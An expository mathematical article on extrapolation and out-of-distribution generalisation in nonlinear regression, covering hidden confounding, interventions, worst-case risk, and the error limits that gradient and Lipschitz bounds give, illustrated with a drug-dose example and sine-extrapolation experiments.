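# Bounded derivatives and approximate out-of-distribution generalisation in nonlinear models

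## What does it mean for a model to generalise beyond its training data?

Regression predicts a number, the response, from other measured quantities, the inputs. An analyst fits a function to cases where both are known, then uses it to predict the response in new cases. The usual theory assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the study of what happens when they don't. The hardest case is extrapolation, where the new inputs lie in a region where the analyst has no data.

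Data alone cannot determine what happens in such a region, so the analyst has to assume something about the unknown relation. A fairly modest assumption is that the relation cannot change too quickly, meaning that its derivatives are bounded. A prediction outside the data may still be wrong under this assumption, but its error has a limit that grows with the distance from the data.

### A study that stops at one unit

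Suppose a clinic tests a drug for high blood pressure. For each patient, the staff record the dose X, between 0 and 1 unit, and the response Y, the drop in blood pressure some weeks later. The *true function* $f$ is the unknown relation between dose and response, and the *learned function* $\hat f$ is the one the analyst fits to the records. Suppose the fit is perfect, and both functions equal $10x$ for every dose from 0 to 1, so a full unit lowers blood pressure by 10 points. Then a doctor prescribes 1.5 units. The benefit might keep rising linearly to 15 points, level off at 11 just past the tested range, or reverse because the larger dose is toxic. The records fit all three possibilities equally well, so $\hat f(1.5)$ is a guess about which one holds.

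The *support* of the training distribution is the closed set of input values that the distribution can produce, here the interval from 0 to 1. (More exactly, a point belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability.) A new group of patients with doses between 0.3 and 0.6 has a different distribution of doses but stays inside the support. A group with doses up to 1.5 does not, and a change of that sort is a *support-extending shift*. The *distance to the support*, δ, measures how far such a shift goes: for each test input take the distance to the nearest point of the training support, then take the largest of these distances,

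$$\delta = \sup_{x \,\in\, \text{test inputs}} \;\inf_{z \,\in\, \text{training support}} \|x - z\|.$$

For the patients on 1.5 units, δ is 0.5. With several inputs, δ depends on the choice of units, because age and dose must be put on a common scale to measure the distance between two patients.

### Hidden causes and interventions

Much of the work on changing inputs assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the distribution of X changes but the distribution of Y given X does not. In the clinic, this assumption fails when doctors give larger doses to sicker patients and nobody records severity, which also affects the response. Patients who took 0.8 units in the study were sicker than average, so their responses follow a different distribution from those of patients assigned 0.8 units at random, even though the drug works the same way in both groups.

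Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *The Difficult Task of Distribution Generalization in Nonlinear Models*, allow for this. In its simplest form their model is

$$X = h_2(H, N_X), \qquad Y = f(X) + \xi, \qquad \xi = h_1(H, N_Y).$$

H represents the hidden causes, and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are independent random noise. The *noise term* ξ, which has mean zero, is the part of the response that the true function of the inputs does not determine. Because H affects both X and ξ, the two can depend on each other, which statisticians call hidden confounding. An ordinary regression estimates the average response among patients who happened to receive dose $x$, which is $f(x) + \mathbb{E}[\xi \mid X = x]$. The second term comes from the hidden causes, not the drug. The model's one real restriction is that $f(X)$ and ξ are added together, which excludes a drug that works twice as well in sicker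 patients.

Christiansen and colleagues use these equations to generate test distributions, so the equations need not describe the clinic's actual causal workings. An *intervention* replaces the rule for X with another and leaves $f$, the hidden causes and the rule for ξ unchanged. Two types of intervention matter here.

A *confounding-removing* intervention makes X independent of H. For example, a randomised trial assigns doses by lottery, so severity no longer affects the dose.

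A *confounding-preserving* intervention lets H act on X only through the same term $h_2(H, N_X)$ as before. The standard example is a shift, where every doctor prescribes half a unit more than she otherwise would. Then $X = h_2(H, N_X) + 0.5$, and sicker patients still get more than the others. The types overlap, since a lottery that ignores everything about the patient satisfies both definitions. Some interventions are of neither type.

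Generalising to an intervention that is neither confounding-preserving nor confounding-removing can be impossible, even when the function does not have to extrapolate. In a linear example from Christiansen and colleagues, the hidden cause is $H = \sigma N_H$, the input is $X = \gamma A + N_X + H/\sigma$ for some observed variable A, and the response is $Y = \beta X + N_Y + H/\sigma$. Since $H/\sigma$ is just $N_H$, the distribution of the training data does not depend on σ. If an intervention sets $X = iH$ for a fixed number $i$, the hidden term in Y becomes $X/(i\sigma)$. The slope of Y on X then changes from β to $\beta + 1/(i\sigma)$, which cannot be learned from any amount of training data. The theory excludes such cases by considering only *well-behaved* sets of interventions, which either consist entirely of confounding-preserving interventions or contain at least one confounding-removing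 intervention.

### Worst-case risk and the definition of generalisation

An analyst rarely knows in advance which intervention will occur. The *worst-case risk* of a candidate function $g$ is its largest mean squared prediction error over a specified set $\mathcal{I}$ of interventions, and a *minimax solution* is a function with the smallest worst-case risk in the class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate functions. Jakobsen's doctoral thesis, *Causality and Generalizability* (2021), describes the two extremes. If the set contains only the trivial intervention, which changes nothing, the minimax solution is the ordinary regression function, the average of Y given X. If the set contains every intervention that fixes X at some value, the true function $f$ is a minimax solution.

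It takes much less than every intervention to get the second result. Under an intervention $i$ the error of $g$ splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_i[(Y - g(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}_i[(f(X) - g(X))^2] + \mathrm{Var}(\xi) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i[\xi\,(f(X) - g(X))].$$

When $g = f$, the first and third terms are zero, so the true function has risk $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ under every intervention. Under a confounding-removing intervention, $\xi$ is independent of $X$ and has mean zero, so the third term is zero for any $g$ and no function can have risk below $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. Therefore $f$ is a minimax solution if the set of interventions contains at least one that removes confounding.

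If all the interventions preserve the confounding, another function can have a lower worst-case risk than $f$. For example, if sicker patients still receive larger doses, the dose carries information about severity, and a function that uses this information predicts better than one that captures only the drug's true effect. Christiansen and colleagues show that any function with a worst-case risk no higher than that of $f$ differs from $f$ by at most $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ in mean square under every intervention in the set. They also show that such a function can do worse than $f$ if the analyst was wrong about which interventions to expect.

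All of this still supposes that someone knows the true model, whereas the analyst has only the training distribution, and many models may produce the same one. Definition 2.1 in the paper deals with this directly. Let M be the true model and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of models that the analyst considers possible. The training distribution admits *distribution generalisation* to $\mathcal{I}$ if for every ε > 0 there is a function $f^*_\varepsilon$ in $\mathcal{F}$ such that, for every model $\tilde M$ in $\mathcal{M}$ with the same training distribution as M,

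$$\left|\, \sup_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde M(i)}\big[(Y - f^*_\varepsilon(X))^2\big] - \inf_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \sup_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde M(i)}\big[(Y - g(X))^2\big] \right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The order of the quantifiers matters because the analyst must choose one function first, and that same function must come within ε of the best possible worst-case risk in every model consistent with the data.

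This can fail in the clinic example. Suppose the intervention gives everybody 1.5 units and only two models fit the records, one with $f(1.5) = 15$ and one with $f(1.5) = 11$. In either model the lowest possible risk is $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$, and predicting $p$ adds $(f(1.5) - p)^2$ to it. The best compromise is $p = 13$, which is 2 points off in both models and so adds 4. No function can add less than 4 in both, so Definition 2.1 does not hold.

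The analyst can instead have *approximate* generalisation, in which the inequality holds with a known, fixed gap on the right-hand side that can't be shrunk at will. Even this is impossible if the possible models include every continuous $f$, because Christiansen and colleagues prove that the gap then has no upper limit. If the functions obey a derivative bound, the gap is finite and depends on the bound and on δ.

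The later paper *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) starts from the same problem but uses a different criterion. It evaluates each candidate function by the largest robust risk compatible with the training distributions, which the analyst then minimises. This criterion is weaker than Definition 2.1, since a function can minimise this maximum and still be far from the best choice in some of the models.

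### Knowing f where there are data

The analyst needs $f$ to be right between 0 and 1 before considering doses of 1.5, and confounding can make it wrong there too. Suppose X is the dose and Y the response, both measured as deviations from their averages. In one model, X is pure noise and $Y = X + N$. In another, a hidden variable H sets $X = H$ and $Y = H + N$. X and Y have the same joint distribution in both models, but raising the dose by one unit raises the response by one unit in the first and has no effect in the second. Jakobsen uses a pair of linear models with this property to make the point that no sample size solves the problem.

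The theory therefore assumes that the training distribution identifies $f$ on the training support (Assumption 1 in Christiansen and colleagues). This means that every model in $\mathcal{M}$ with the same training distribution as the true model has the same function there, $\tilde f(x) = f(x)$ for all $x$ in the support. The assumption holds when there is no hidden confounding and the functions are continuous. The average of Y given X then equals $f$ with probability one, and two continuous functions that agree with probability one agree on the entire support. Agreement at every point matters because an intervention may set the dose to exactly 0.7, a value with probability zero in the study.

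The usual remedy for hidden confounding is an *instrumental variable*, an observed quantity that affects X and has no connection with Y except through X. If clinics differ in their habitual doses for reasons unrelated to their patients' health, the clinic can serve as an instrument. In linear models, the instrument identifies the effect as long as it varies enough to move all the inputs. The conditions for nonlinear functions are much more technical, and Assumption 1 is a strong assumption.

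Under this assumption, exact generalisation holds for every well-behaved set of interventions that stays inside the training support. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) gives a guarantee that is also limited to the training support. The function that minimises error under intervention on X also minimises the worst-case error over all intervention distributions on that support. In practice the limit is tighter, because samples are finite. A normal distribution's support is the whole real line, so in theory nothing can extend it, but any finite sample lies in a bounded region, and generalising beyond that region again requires constraints on $f$.

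### From a gradient bound to a Lipschitz constant

The *gradient* $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of partial derivatives of $f$ at $x$, and its length is the slope of $f$ in the steepest direction. With a single input, this length is the absolute value of the ordinary derivative. The constraint here is a *gradient bound* $K$, a number that this length is assumed never to exceed. In the clinic example, $K$ must be at least 10 because the slope within the study is 10. The response that climbs to 15 and the one that flattens out at 11 are both compatible with $K = 10$.

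The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the smallest number L such that

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y \text{ in the domain}.$$

The gradient concerns single points and the Lipschitz constant concerns pairs of points, possibly far apart. Extrapolation needs the second, since it compares a dose of 1.5 with a dose of 1. To get from one to the other, walk along the straight line from $y$ to $x$ and define $\varphi(t) = f(y + t(x - y))$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. By the chain rule $\varphi'(t)$ is the inner product of the gradient at that point of the line with $x - y$. By the mean value theorem there is some $t^*$ with $f(x) - f(y) = \varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = \varphi'(t^*)$. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

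$$|f(x) - f(y)| = \big|\nabla f(y + t^*(x - y)) \cdot (x - y)\big| \le K\,\|x - y\|.$$

The walk requires every point between $y$ and $x$ to lie in the domain of $f$, and a domain with this property for all pairs of points is *convex*. Without convexity the conclusion can fail badly. Suppose the domain consists of doses from 0 to 1 and from 1.4 to 1.6, and $f$ is 0 on the first interval and 100 on the second. The gradient is zero everywhere, so it satisfies any bound $K$, yet $f$ jumps by 100 across a gap of 0.4 and has Lipschitz constant 250. The conclusion can also fail when the domain is connected. The slope of a spiral car park ramp is gentle throughout, but two cars close together on either side of the central wall can be a storey apart in height.

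Christiansen and colleagues define their gradient-bounded class on a domain that can be any subset of $\mathbb{R}^d$, and their proof applies the mean value theorem to any two points in it. That step needs the domain to be convex, which their definition does not require. An easy fix is to require that the functions be defined, and obey the bound, on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ or on some convex set that contains both the training and the test inputs. The training support itself can still have any number of holes.

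### Where the idea comes from

The causal framework first appeared in a June 2020 preprint, which was revised in 2021 and published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* as "A causal framework for distribution generalization". The mathematics of extending a Lipschitz function beyond its data is much older. Edward McShane published "Extension of range of functions" in 1934, and papers on regression such as *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) still cite it. His theorem, often also named after Hassler Whitney, is that a real-valued function with Lipschitz constant L on any subset of a space extends to the whole space with the same constant.

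There are usually many such extensions, including a highest and a lowest. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) uses the average of these two as its estimate when the data are noise-free. McShane's subset does not have to be convex. An analyst who assumes a Lipschitz constant directly, without using the gradient, avoids the car park problem.

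## Why does exact extrapolation fail for differentiable functions?

Exact generalisation fails when the test inputs fill some region outside the training support, even if the analyst has an unlimited sample, knows $f$ completely on the support, and is guaranteed that $f$ is continuous. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) proves this as Proposition 4.7. For any prediction function $\bar f$ and any number $c$, there is a model with the same training distribution in which the worst-case risk of $\bar f$ is at least $c$ above the best possible.

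### Building a rival to the true function

The proof constructs the model explicitly. It takes a region $B$ outside the support that some intervention reaches with probability at least ε, leaving a gap between $B$ and the support. It then defines a second function $\tilde f$ that equals $f$ on the support and $\bar f + \gamma$ on $B$, where γ is a constant chosen later. In the gap, $\tilde f$ can follow any continuous path between its values on either side. Past the far side of the newly reached region, it returns to $f$. The hidden causes, the noise and the rule for X stay the same.

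The rival model has the same training distribution as the true one, because every training input lies in the support, where $\tilde f = f$. It also satisfies Assumption 1, which concerns only the values of $f$ on the support. The analyst therefore cannot rule it out.

Now suppose the rival model is the true one. Whenever an input lands in $B$, the prediction error $Y - \bar f(X)$ is $\gamma + \xi$. Write $\mathbf{1}_B$ for the indicator that is 1 when X lies in $B$ and 0 otherwise. Then

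$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - \bar f(X))^2] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[(\gamma + \xi)^2\,\mathbf{1}_B] \;\ge\; \varepsilon\gamma^2 - 2\gamma\sqrt{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}.$$

The first inequality ignores errors outside $B$. The second drops the $\xi^2$ term and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality on the cross term, in case the noise is correlated with landing in $B$. Meanwhile $\tilde f$ has risk $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ under every intervention, so the best worst-case risk in the rival model is no higher than that. For $\bar f$ to be worse by $c$, it is enough that the right-hand side equals $c + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. This is a quadratic equation in γ, and its positive solution is

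$$\gamma = \frac{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi) + c} + \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

In the clinic the support is the interval from 0 to 1. Suppose an intervention assigns doses uniformly between 1 and 2, and let $B$ be the doses between 1.25 and 1.75, so that ε = 0.5. With a noise variance of 0.25 and a required excess risk of 10,

$$\gamma = \frac{\sqrt{10.5} + 0.5}{\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 5.29.$$

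So if the true response in the middle of the new range is 5.29 points above the prediction, the prediction's mean squared error is at least 10 above the best possible. The formula slightly overstates the required rise here, because assigning the doses by lottery makes ξ independent of X. The cross term then disappears, and a rise of $\sqrt{10/0.5} \approx 4.47$ would be enough. Since γ grows roughly with the square root of $c$, an excess risk of 1,000 needs a rise of only about 45.

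The proposition requires the new inputs to include an open region. This assumption is convenient for the proof, but the problem arises without it. If the intervention gives everybody exactly 1.5 units, the rival only has to be higher at that dose, and the same calculation works with ε = 1.

### Infinitely differentiable rivals

Proposition 4.7 is about continuous functions, but exact generalisation can also fail when $f$ is differentiable. Christiansen and colleagues remark on this without giving a separate proof. A standard construction, the smooth bump, proves it even for infinitely differentiable functions, so the failure does not depend on $f$ having corners.

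Start with the function $\psi(t) = e^{-1/t}$ for $t > 0$ and $\psi(t) = 0$ for $t \le 0$. On the positive side, each derivative is a polynomial in $1/t$ multiplied by $e^{-1/t}$, and this tends to 0 as $t$ approaches 0. All the derivatives therefore match where the two pieces meet. The ratio

$$s(t) = \frac{\psi(t)}{\psi(t) + \psi(1-t)}$$

is 0 for $t \le 0$, is 1 for $t \ge 1$, and rises smoothly in between. Multiplying a rising step by a falling one gives a bump,

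$$b(x) = s\!\left(\frac{x-1}{0.25}\right)\, s\!\left(\frac{2-x}{0.25}\right),$$

which is 0 for doses up to 1, stays at 1 from 1.25 to 1.75, and is 0 again from 2 onwards. The rival is then

$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + b(x)\,\big(\bar f(x) + \gamma - f(x)\big).$$

If $f$ and $\bar f$ are infinitely differentiable, so is $\tilde f$. The proof uses only the fact that $\tilde f$ equals $f$ on the support and $\bar f + \gamma$ on the raised region. With several inputs, the proof can use a smooth bump over a small ball instead.

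All the derivatives of $b$ are zero at dose 1. An analyst who somehow knew not only $f$ but every derivative of $f$ at the edge of the support still could not exclude the rival. (She could if she knew that $f$ was analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around each point, because two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere.)

The rival's one implausible feature is its steepness. Suppose the analyst predicts with $f$ itself. The rival equals her prediction at dose 1 and exceeds it by 5.29 at dose 1.25. By the mean value theorem, its slope must exceed the slope of her prediction by at least $5.29/0.25 \approx 21$ somewhere in between. For the smooth version, the gap grows slowly near both ends of this interval, so it must grow faster in the middle, where the excess slope is about 42.

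A differentiable function can have slopes of any size, but a gradient bound limits them. If two functions both have slopes between $-K$ and $K$, the slope of their difference is at most $2K$ in absolute value, so any $K$ below about 10.6, including the value $K = 10$ from the clinic, rules out every version of this rival function.

### What exact generalisation requires

Exact extrapolation requires a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ in which any two functions that agree at every point of the support agree everywhere. Christiansen and colleagues make this requirement their Assumption 2. Under Assumptions 1 and 2, their Proposition 4.4 gives exact generalisation to every well-behaved set of interventions, however far the test distribution is from the training distribution.

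When some intervention removes the confounding, the true function is a minimax solution. The training distribution determines it on the support, and Assumption 2 determines it everywhere else. When all the interventions preserve the confounding, the analyst can reconstruct the test distributions. She knows $f$ on the support, so she can calculate $\xi = Y - f(X)$ for each training record, which gives her the joint distribution of dose and noise. If an intervention makes every doctor prescribe half a unit more, she adds 0.5 to each dose, keeps the same $\xi$, and evaluates $f$ at the new dose. This gives her the distribution of $X$ and $Y$ after the intervention, from which she can calculate the risk of any candidate function.

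Some familiar classes satisfy Assumption 2. Take all weighted sums $w^\top \nu(x)$ of a fixed list of functions $\nu(x) = (\nu_1(x), \dots, \nu_k(x))$, and suppose that the matrix $\mathbb{E}[\nu(X)\nu(X)^\top]$ is strictly positive definite under the training distribution. If two members agree on the support, their difference is a weighted sum that is zero there, so

$$0 = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top \nu(X))^2\big] = w^\top\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(X)\nu(X)^\top\big]\, w,$$

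which forces $w = 0$. Quadratic functions are an example. If $f$ is a quadratic and equals $10x$ between 0 and 1, its other coefficients are zero and $f(1.5) = 15$. The response that levels off at 11 is no longer possible, but the choice of quadratics excluded it, and the study had nothing to do with it. Differentiable functions that continue in a straight line outside the support also satisfy the assumption.

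Assumption 2 is stronger than some problems need. If no patient will receive more than 2 units, it doesn't matter whether two functions differ at a dose of 50. But Proposition 4.7 means some restriction of this type is unavoidable when the candidates would otherwise include all continuous functions. A gradient bound is too weak for exact extrapolation, since $K = 10$ still allows values of both 15 and 11 at dose 1.5.

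### Functions that nearly agree

Assumption 2 is about functions that agree exactly, and about an analyst with unlimited data. Real samples are finite and noisy, and this adds a difficulty. Consider the sine function and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

The sine and the polynomial are almost identical on the window from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, but they separate quickly beyond it. At $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A class containing only these two functions satisfies Assumption 2, because they differ slightly on the window. Data from the window are therefore enough, in principle, to choose between them.

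Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how hard that choice is. They define two functions $P_1$ and $P_2$ as $\varepsilon_W$-*observationally equivalent* on a training window W if the root mean squared difference between them, over the training inputs, is at most $\varepsilon_W$. Suppose one of the two generated $n$ independent readings with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and some rule $T$ uses the readings to guess which one. Proposition 1 of the paper limits how well any rule can do in the worse of the two cases:

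$$\min_{k \in \{1,2\}} \Pr\nolimits_k[T = k] \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_W}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

To prove the limit, we bound the success rate averaged over the two cases, which is at least the rate in the worse case. For a fixed set of inputs, the readings under each function follow a Gaussian distribution in $n$ dimensions. The two distributions have the same spread, and the distance between their centres is $S_n = \sqrt{\sum_i (P_1(x_i) - P_2(x_i))^2}$. The best rule picks the nearer centre and is right with probability $\Phi(S_n/2\sigma)$. The inputs are random, so we then average this probability over them. The mean of $S_n^2$ is at most $n\varepsilon_W^2$, and since $\Phi(\sqrt{v}/2\sigma)$ is concave in $v$, Jensen's inequality gives the stated limit.

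For the sine and its polynomial, Aguilar and colleagues put $\varepsilon_W$ at 0.0016, about 0.2% of the sine's root mean square. With 128 readings and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the limit is $\Phi(0.09)$, or about 54%, barely better than guessing. Raising the limit to 95% would take more than 42,000 readings. If two functions agree exactly on the window, as $f$ and the bump rival do, then $\varepsilon_W = 0$ and the limit is 50% for every sample size.

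The limit also applies to cross-validation and other uses of held-out data when those data come from the same window, W, because splitting the sample adds no readings from outside W.

Readings from just outside the window are far more informative. At $x = 4$, less than one unit past the edge, the polynomial is 0.095 above the sine. By the same calculation, 25 readings there with the same noise are enough to pick the right function with probability 99%. Aguilar and colleagues also calculate how far outside the window the readings must extend. If the gap grows by at least $r$ per unit of distance past the edge, a strip of width $\sqrt{3}\,\varepsilon_W/r$ has a root mean squared gap of at least $\varepsilon_W$. The number of readings needed in the strip depends on the noise.

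### The sine experiment

Aguilar and colleagues trained a neural network with five hidden layers of 256 units on 128 noise-free values of the sine between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, and tested it from $\pi$ to $3\pi$. One version received the raw input $x$, and another with the same architecture received the Fourier features $(\sin x, \cos x)$. They made the same comparison with TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from small tables, and TimesFM, a pretrained model that forecasts time series, leaving the weights of both unchanged. Error here is the average absolute error as a percentage of the average absolute value of the sine, so always predicting zero gives an error of 100%.

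| Model | Inside the window, raw input | Outside, raw input | Outside, Fourier features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.3% | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 0.2% | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | not reported | 8.9% | 1.0% |

On raw inputs, the network and TabPFN did worse outside the training interval than a constant prediction of zero. The network's curve stayed smooth and eventually levelled off. With Fourier features, $x$ and $x - 2\pi$ have the same sine and cosine, so every test input has the same features as a point in the training interval. The distance δ to the support is then zero, and the models no longer have to extrapolate.

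This success is less impressive than it looks, because one of the two features is the function the network has to learn. Linear regression on the same features needs only a weight of 1 on the sine, and its error was 0.0%. The experiment shows that a model with a correct assumption extrapolates well, but it gives no method for finding that assumption from the window.

TimesFM's 8.9% error on raw inputs needs a similar qualification. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values of the Taylor polynomial instead, its forecast had an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial that had produced the data. It continued the wave in both cases, presumably because pretraining had biased it towards periodic series, which suits only the sine.

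The paper acknowledges that Proposition 1 does not explain these failures. The experiment has no noise, so anyone who knew the two candidate functions could pick the right one by comparing them with the data. But the network can represent an enormous number of functions that fit 128 points to within 0.3%, and training ends at one of them.

A further experiment comes closer to the choice an analyst faces. Aguilar and colleagues selected among four regressions (on Fourier features, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line) using 200 slightly noisy readings of the sine between $-\pi$ and 0. Cross-validation selected the Fourier regression in 244 of 300 trials and one of the polynomials in the other 56. When they instead scored the four on 100 readings between 0 and $\pi$, the Fourier regression scored best every time. This test is generous because the extra interval is as wide as the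 original, but the improvement is in the direction the theory predicts.

Aguilar and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to the size of its orbit and the mass of its star, and the relation is linear in logarithms. They fitted models to 1,881 exoplanets that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance, then predicted the periods of 481 planets farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%. A neural network trained on the raw quantities had an error of 6.9% inside the training range and 79.0% outside it. Giving the network the logarithms reduced the outside error only to 60.9%, so accurate extrapolation required a model that continues in a straight line as well as the right features.

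A model with the wrong assumption can even fit better inside the training range than one with the correct assumption. In a test with two periodic inputs, features whose frequency was 10% too low gave a root mean squared error of 0.004 inside the training range, against 0.008 for the correct frequency. Outside the range, the error was 0.258 for the wrong frequency and 0.008 for the correct one.

### Smoothness and numerical bounds

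Aguilar and colleagues distinguish their result from David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all learning algorithms have the same average error on unseen inputs if every possible labelling is equally likely. Wolpert's conclusion no longer follows if we assume that the target is smooth or regular in some other way. They argue that this assumption doesn't help distinguish the sine from its polynomial, because both are infinitely differentiable and have bounded derivatives on the window.

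A numerical bound on the slope can separate the sine from the polynomial if it holds outside the window as well as inside. Smoothness alone cannot, and neither can a bound that holds only inside the window. The slope of the sine never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The slope of the polynomial also stays within 1 on the window, but it passes 1 before $x = 5$ and is about 856 at $3\pi$. An analyst with good reason to believe in $K = 1$ over the whole range could discard the polynomial without collecting another reading.

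Knowing the sine on a window that ends at $\pi$, and that its slope never exceeds $K = 1$ in absolute value, is not enough to determine its values beyond the window. For example, the function that follows the sine up to $\pi$ and then continues along the straight line $-(x - \pi)$ is continuously differentiable and satisfies the same slope bound. At $3\pi$ it equals $-2\pi$, or about −6.3, while the sine equals 0. Differentiable continuations that satisfy the bound can take any value at $3\pi$ from $-2\pi$ up to, but not including, $2\pi$.

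## What does a bound on the gradient guarantee?

If the true function and the learned function agree on the training support, and neither has a gradient longer than $K$, then they differ by at most $2K\delta$ at every test input. Christiansen and colleagues derive their limits on the worst-case risk from this inequality.

For one input the proof takes a single line. Let $x$ be a test dose outside the support and let $z$ be the nearest dose inside it, which exists because the support is closed. The two functions agree at $z$, so they can separate only on the way from $z$ to $x$, and on that stretch neither can move by more than $K|x-z|$:

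$$|f(x)-\hat f(x)| \;\le\; |f(x)-f(z)| + |\hat f(z)-\hat f(x)| \;\le\; 2K|x-z| \;\le\; 2K\delta.$$

In the clinic, with $K = 10$ and a dose of 1.5 units, the limit is 10 points. Two functions can come this far apart if one keeps climbing to 15 while the other turns round at dose 1 and falls as steeply as it rose, to 5. (A differentiable function cannot turn on the spot, so it can come as close to 5 as one likes without reaching it.)

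The same argument works for several inputs, with $|x-z|$ replaced by the Euclidean distance between two points, as long as $K$ is also a Lipschitz constant. The proof needs $K$ to limit the length of the gradient, but Christiansen and colleagues write their bound as $\|\nabla f\|_\infty \le K$, which a reader could take as a limit on each partial derivative separately. That limit would be too weak. If all $d$ partial derivatives equal $K$, the gradient has length $K\sqrt d$, so with 100 inputs the two functions could differ by ten times as much as the lemma allows.

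### The envelope and its midpoint

The lemma compares two functions. An analyst would also like to know which values $f(x)$ can take at all. Each dose $z$ in the support restricts $f(x)$ to the interval from $f(z) - K|x-z|$ to $f(z) + K|x-z|$. All these restrictions hold at once, so $f(x)$ lies between

$$\ell(x) = \sup_{z}\,\{f(z) - K|x-z|\} \quad\text{and}\quad u(x) = \inf_{z}\,\{f(z) + K|x-z|\},$$

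where $z$ ranges over the support. These two limits form the *extrapolation envelope*. They are the lowest and highest of McShane's extensions.

No argument from the same assumptions can narrow the envelope, because $u$ is itself a function that fits the data and has Lipschitz constant $K$. To check the Lipschitz constant, take any two doses $x$ and $y$. For every $z$ we have $|x-z| \le |y-z| + |x-y|$, and therefore

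$$f(z) + K|x-z| \;\le\; f(z) + K|y-z| + K|x-y|.$$

Minimising both sides over $z$ gives $u(x) \le u(y) + K|x-y|$, and swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the other direction. If $x$ is in the support, choosing $z = x$ shows that $u(x) \le f(x)$, and no other $z$ gives a smaller value because $f$ also obeys the bound, so $u(x) = f(x)$. *McShane-Whitney extensions in constructive analysis* (2018) uses the same argument for the lower limit. Weighted averages of $\ell$ and $u$ give every value between them, and *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* (2026) proves that the interval from $\ell(x)$ to $u(x)$ is exactly the set of values that Lipschitz functions fitting the data can take at $x$.

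The single prediction with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint of the interval. If the analyst predicts $p$, the truth may be as high as $u$ or as low as $\ell$, so her worst error is the larger of $u - p$ and $p - \ell$. These add up to $u - \ell$, so the larger is at least half of that, and exactly half only when $p = (\ell + u)/2$. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* allows any weighted average of the two limits and also finds that equal weights give the smallest worst-case bound. *Interpolation of Lipschitz functions* calls this prediction central interpolation and gives an efficient algorithm for computing it from scattered data with several inputs.

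In the clinic example, the envelope at 1.5 units runs from 5 to 15, so the best prediction under the midpoint rule is 10, the response at the highest dose in the study, 1 unit. Past the end of any one-dimensional study, the rule always predicts the response at the endpoint. Since $f$ never rises faster than $K$, the quantity $f(z) - Kz$ cannot increase with $z$. For any dose $x$ above 1, the upper limit is the lowest value of $f(z) + K(x-z)$ over the studied doses $z$, which therefore occurs at $z = 1$. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit. The envelope is therefore $f(1) \pm K(x-1)$, and its midpoint is $f(1)$ for every such dose.

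An analyst who extends the straight line to 15 can be wrong by 10 points, whereas one who predicts 10 can be wrong by at most 5. That the response was climbing steadily right up to dose 1 makes no difference. Most people would give it some weight, but in doing so they assume that slopes persist, and a gradient bound contains nothing of the kind. (A limit on the second derivative does.)

### A gap between two ranges

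Extrapolation gets easier when there are data on both sides. Suppose another study tested doses from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 but nothing in between, with $f(1) = 0$, $f(2) = 1$ and $K = 1.5$. Only the two ends of the gap matter, for the reason just given. At a dose of 1.5, the left end restricts $f$ to the interval from −0.75 to 0.75, and the right end restricts it to the interval from 0.25 to 1.75. Both hold, so

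$$0.25 \le f(1.5) \le 0.75.$$

The midpoint is 0.5, and its error is at most 0.25. The lemma by itself gives a much looser bound here because it uses only the nearest support point, at distance 0.5. It allows two functions to differ by up to $2 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, three times the width of the envelope.

If a gap is $w$ wide and the response changes by $\Delta$ across it, the envelope at the centre of the gap has width $Kw - |\Delta|$, here $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. A function with slope at most 1.5 can change by at most 1.5 across this gap, and it must change by 1 to match the response at the far end. With $K = 1$, only the straight line would fit, so the analyst would know $f$ exactly throughout the gap. With $K = 0.8$, the lower limit at the centre would be 0.6 and the upper limit 0.4. No function satisfies both, so the analyst would learn that $K$ was too small.

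The midpoint curve across the gap stays at 0 until a dose of about 1.17, climbs with slope 1.5 until about 1.83, and then stays at 1. A straight line from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ looks far more natural and agrees with the midpoint curve at the centre of the gap. But at 1.17 the line predicts 0.17 while the true value could be as low as −0.25, an error of 0.42. The midpoint curve is never off by more than 0.25. Its strange shape keeps the worst-case error low, but may make it a poor guess at how the response to a drug actually changes with dose.

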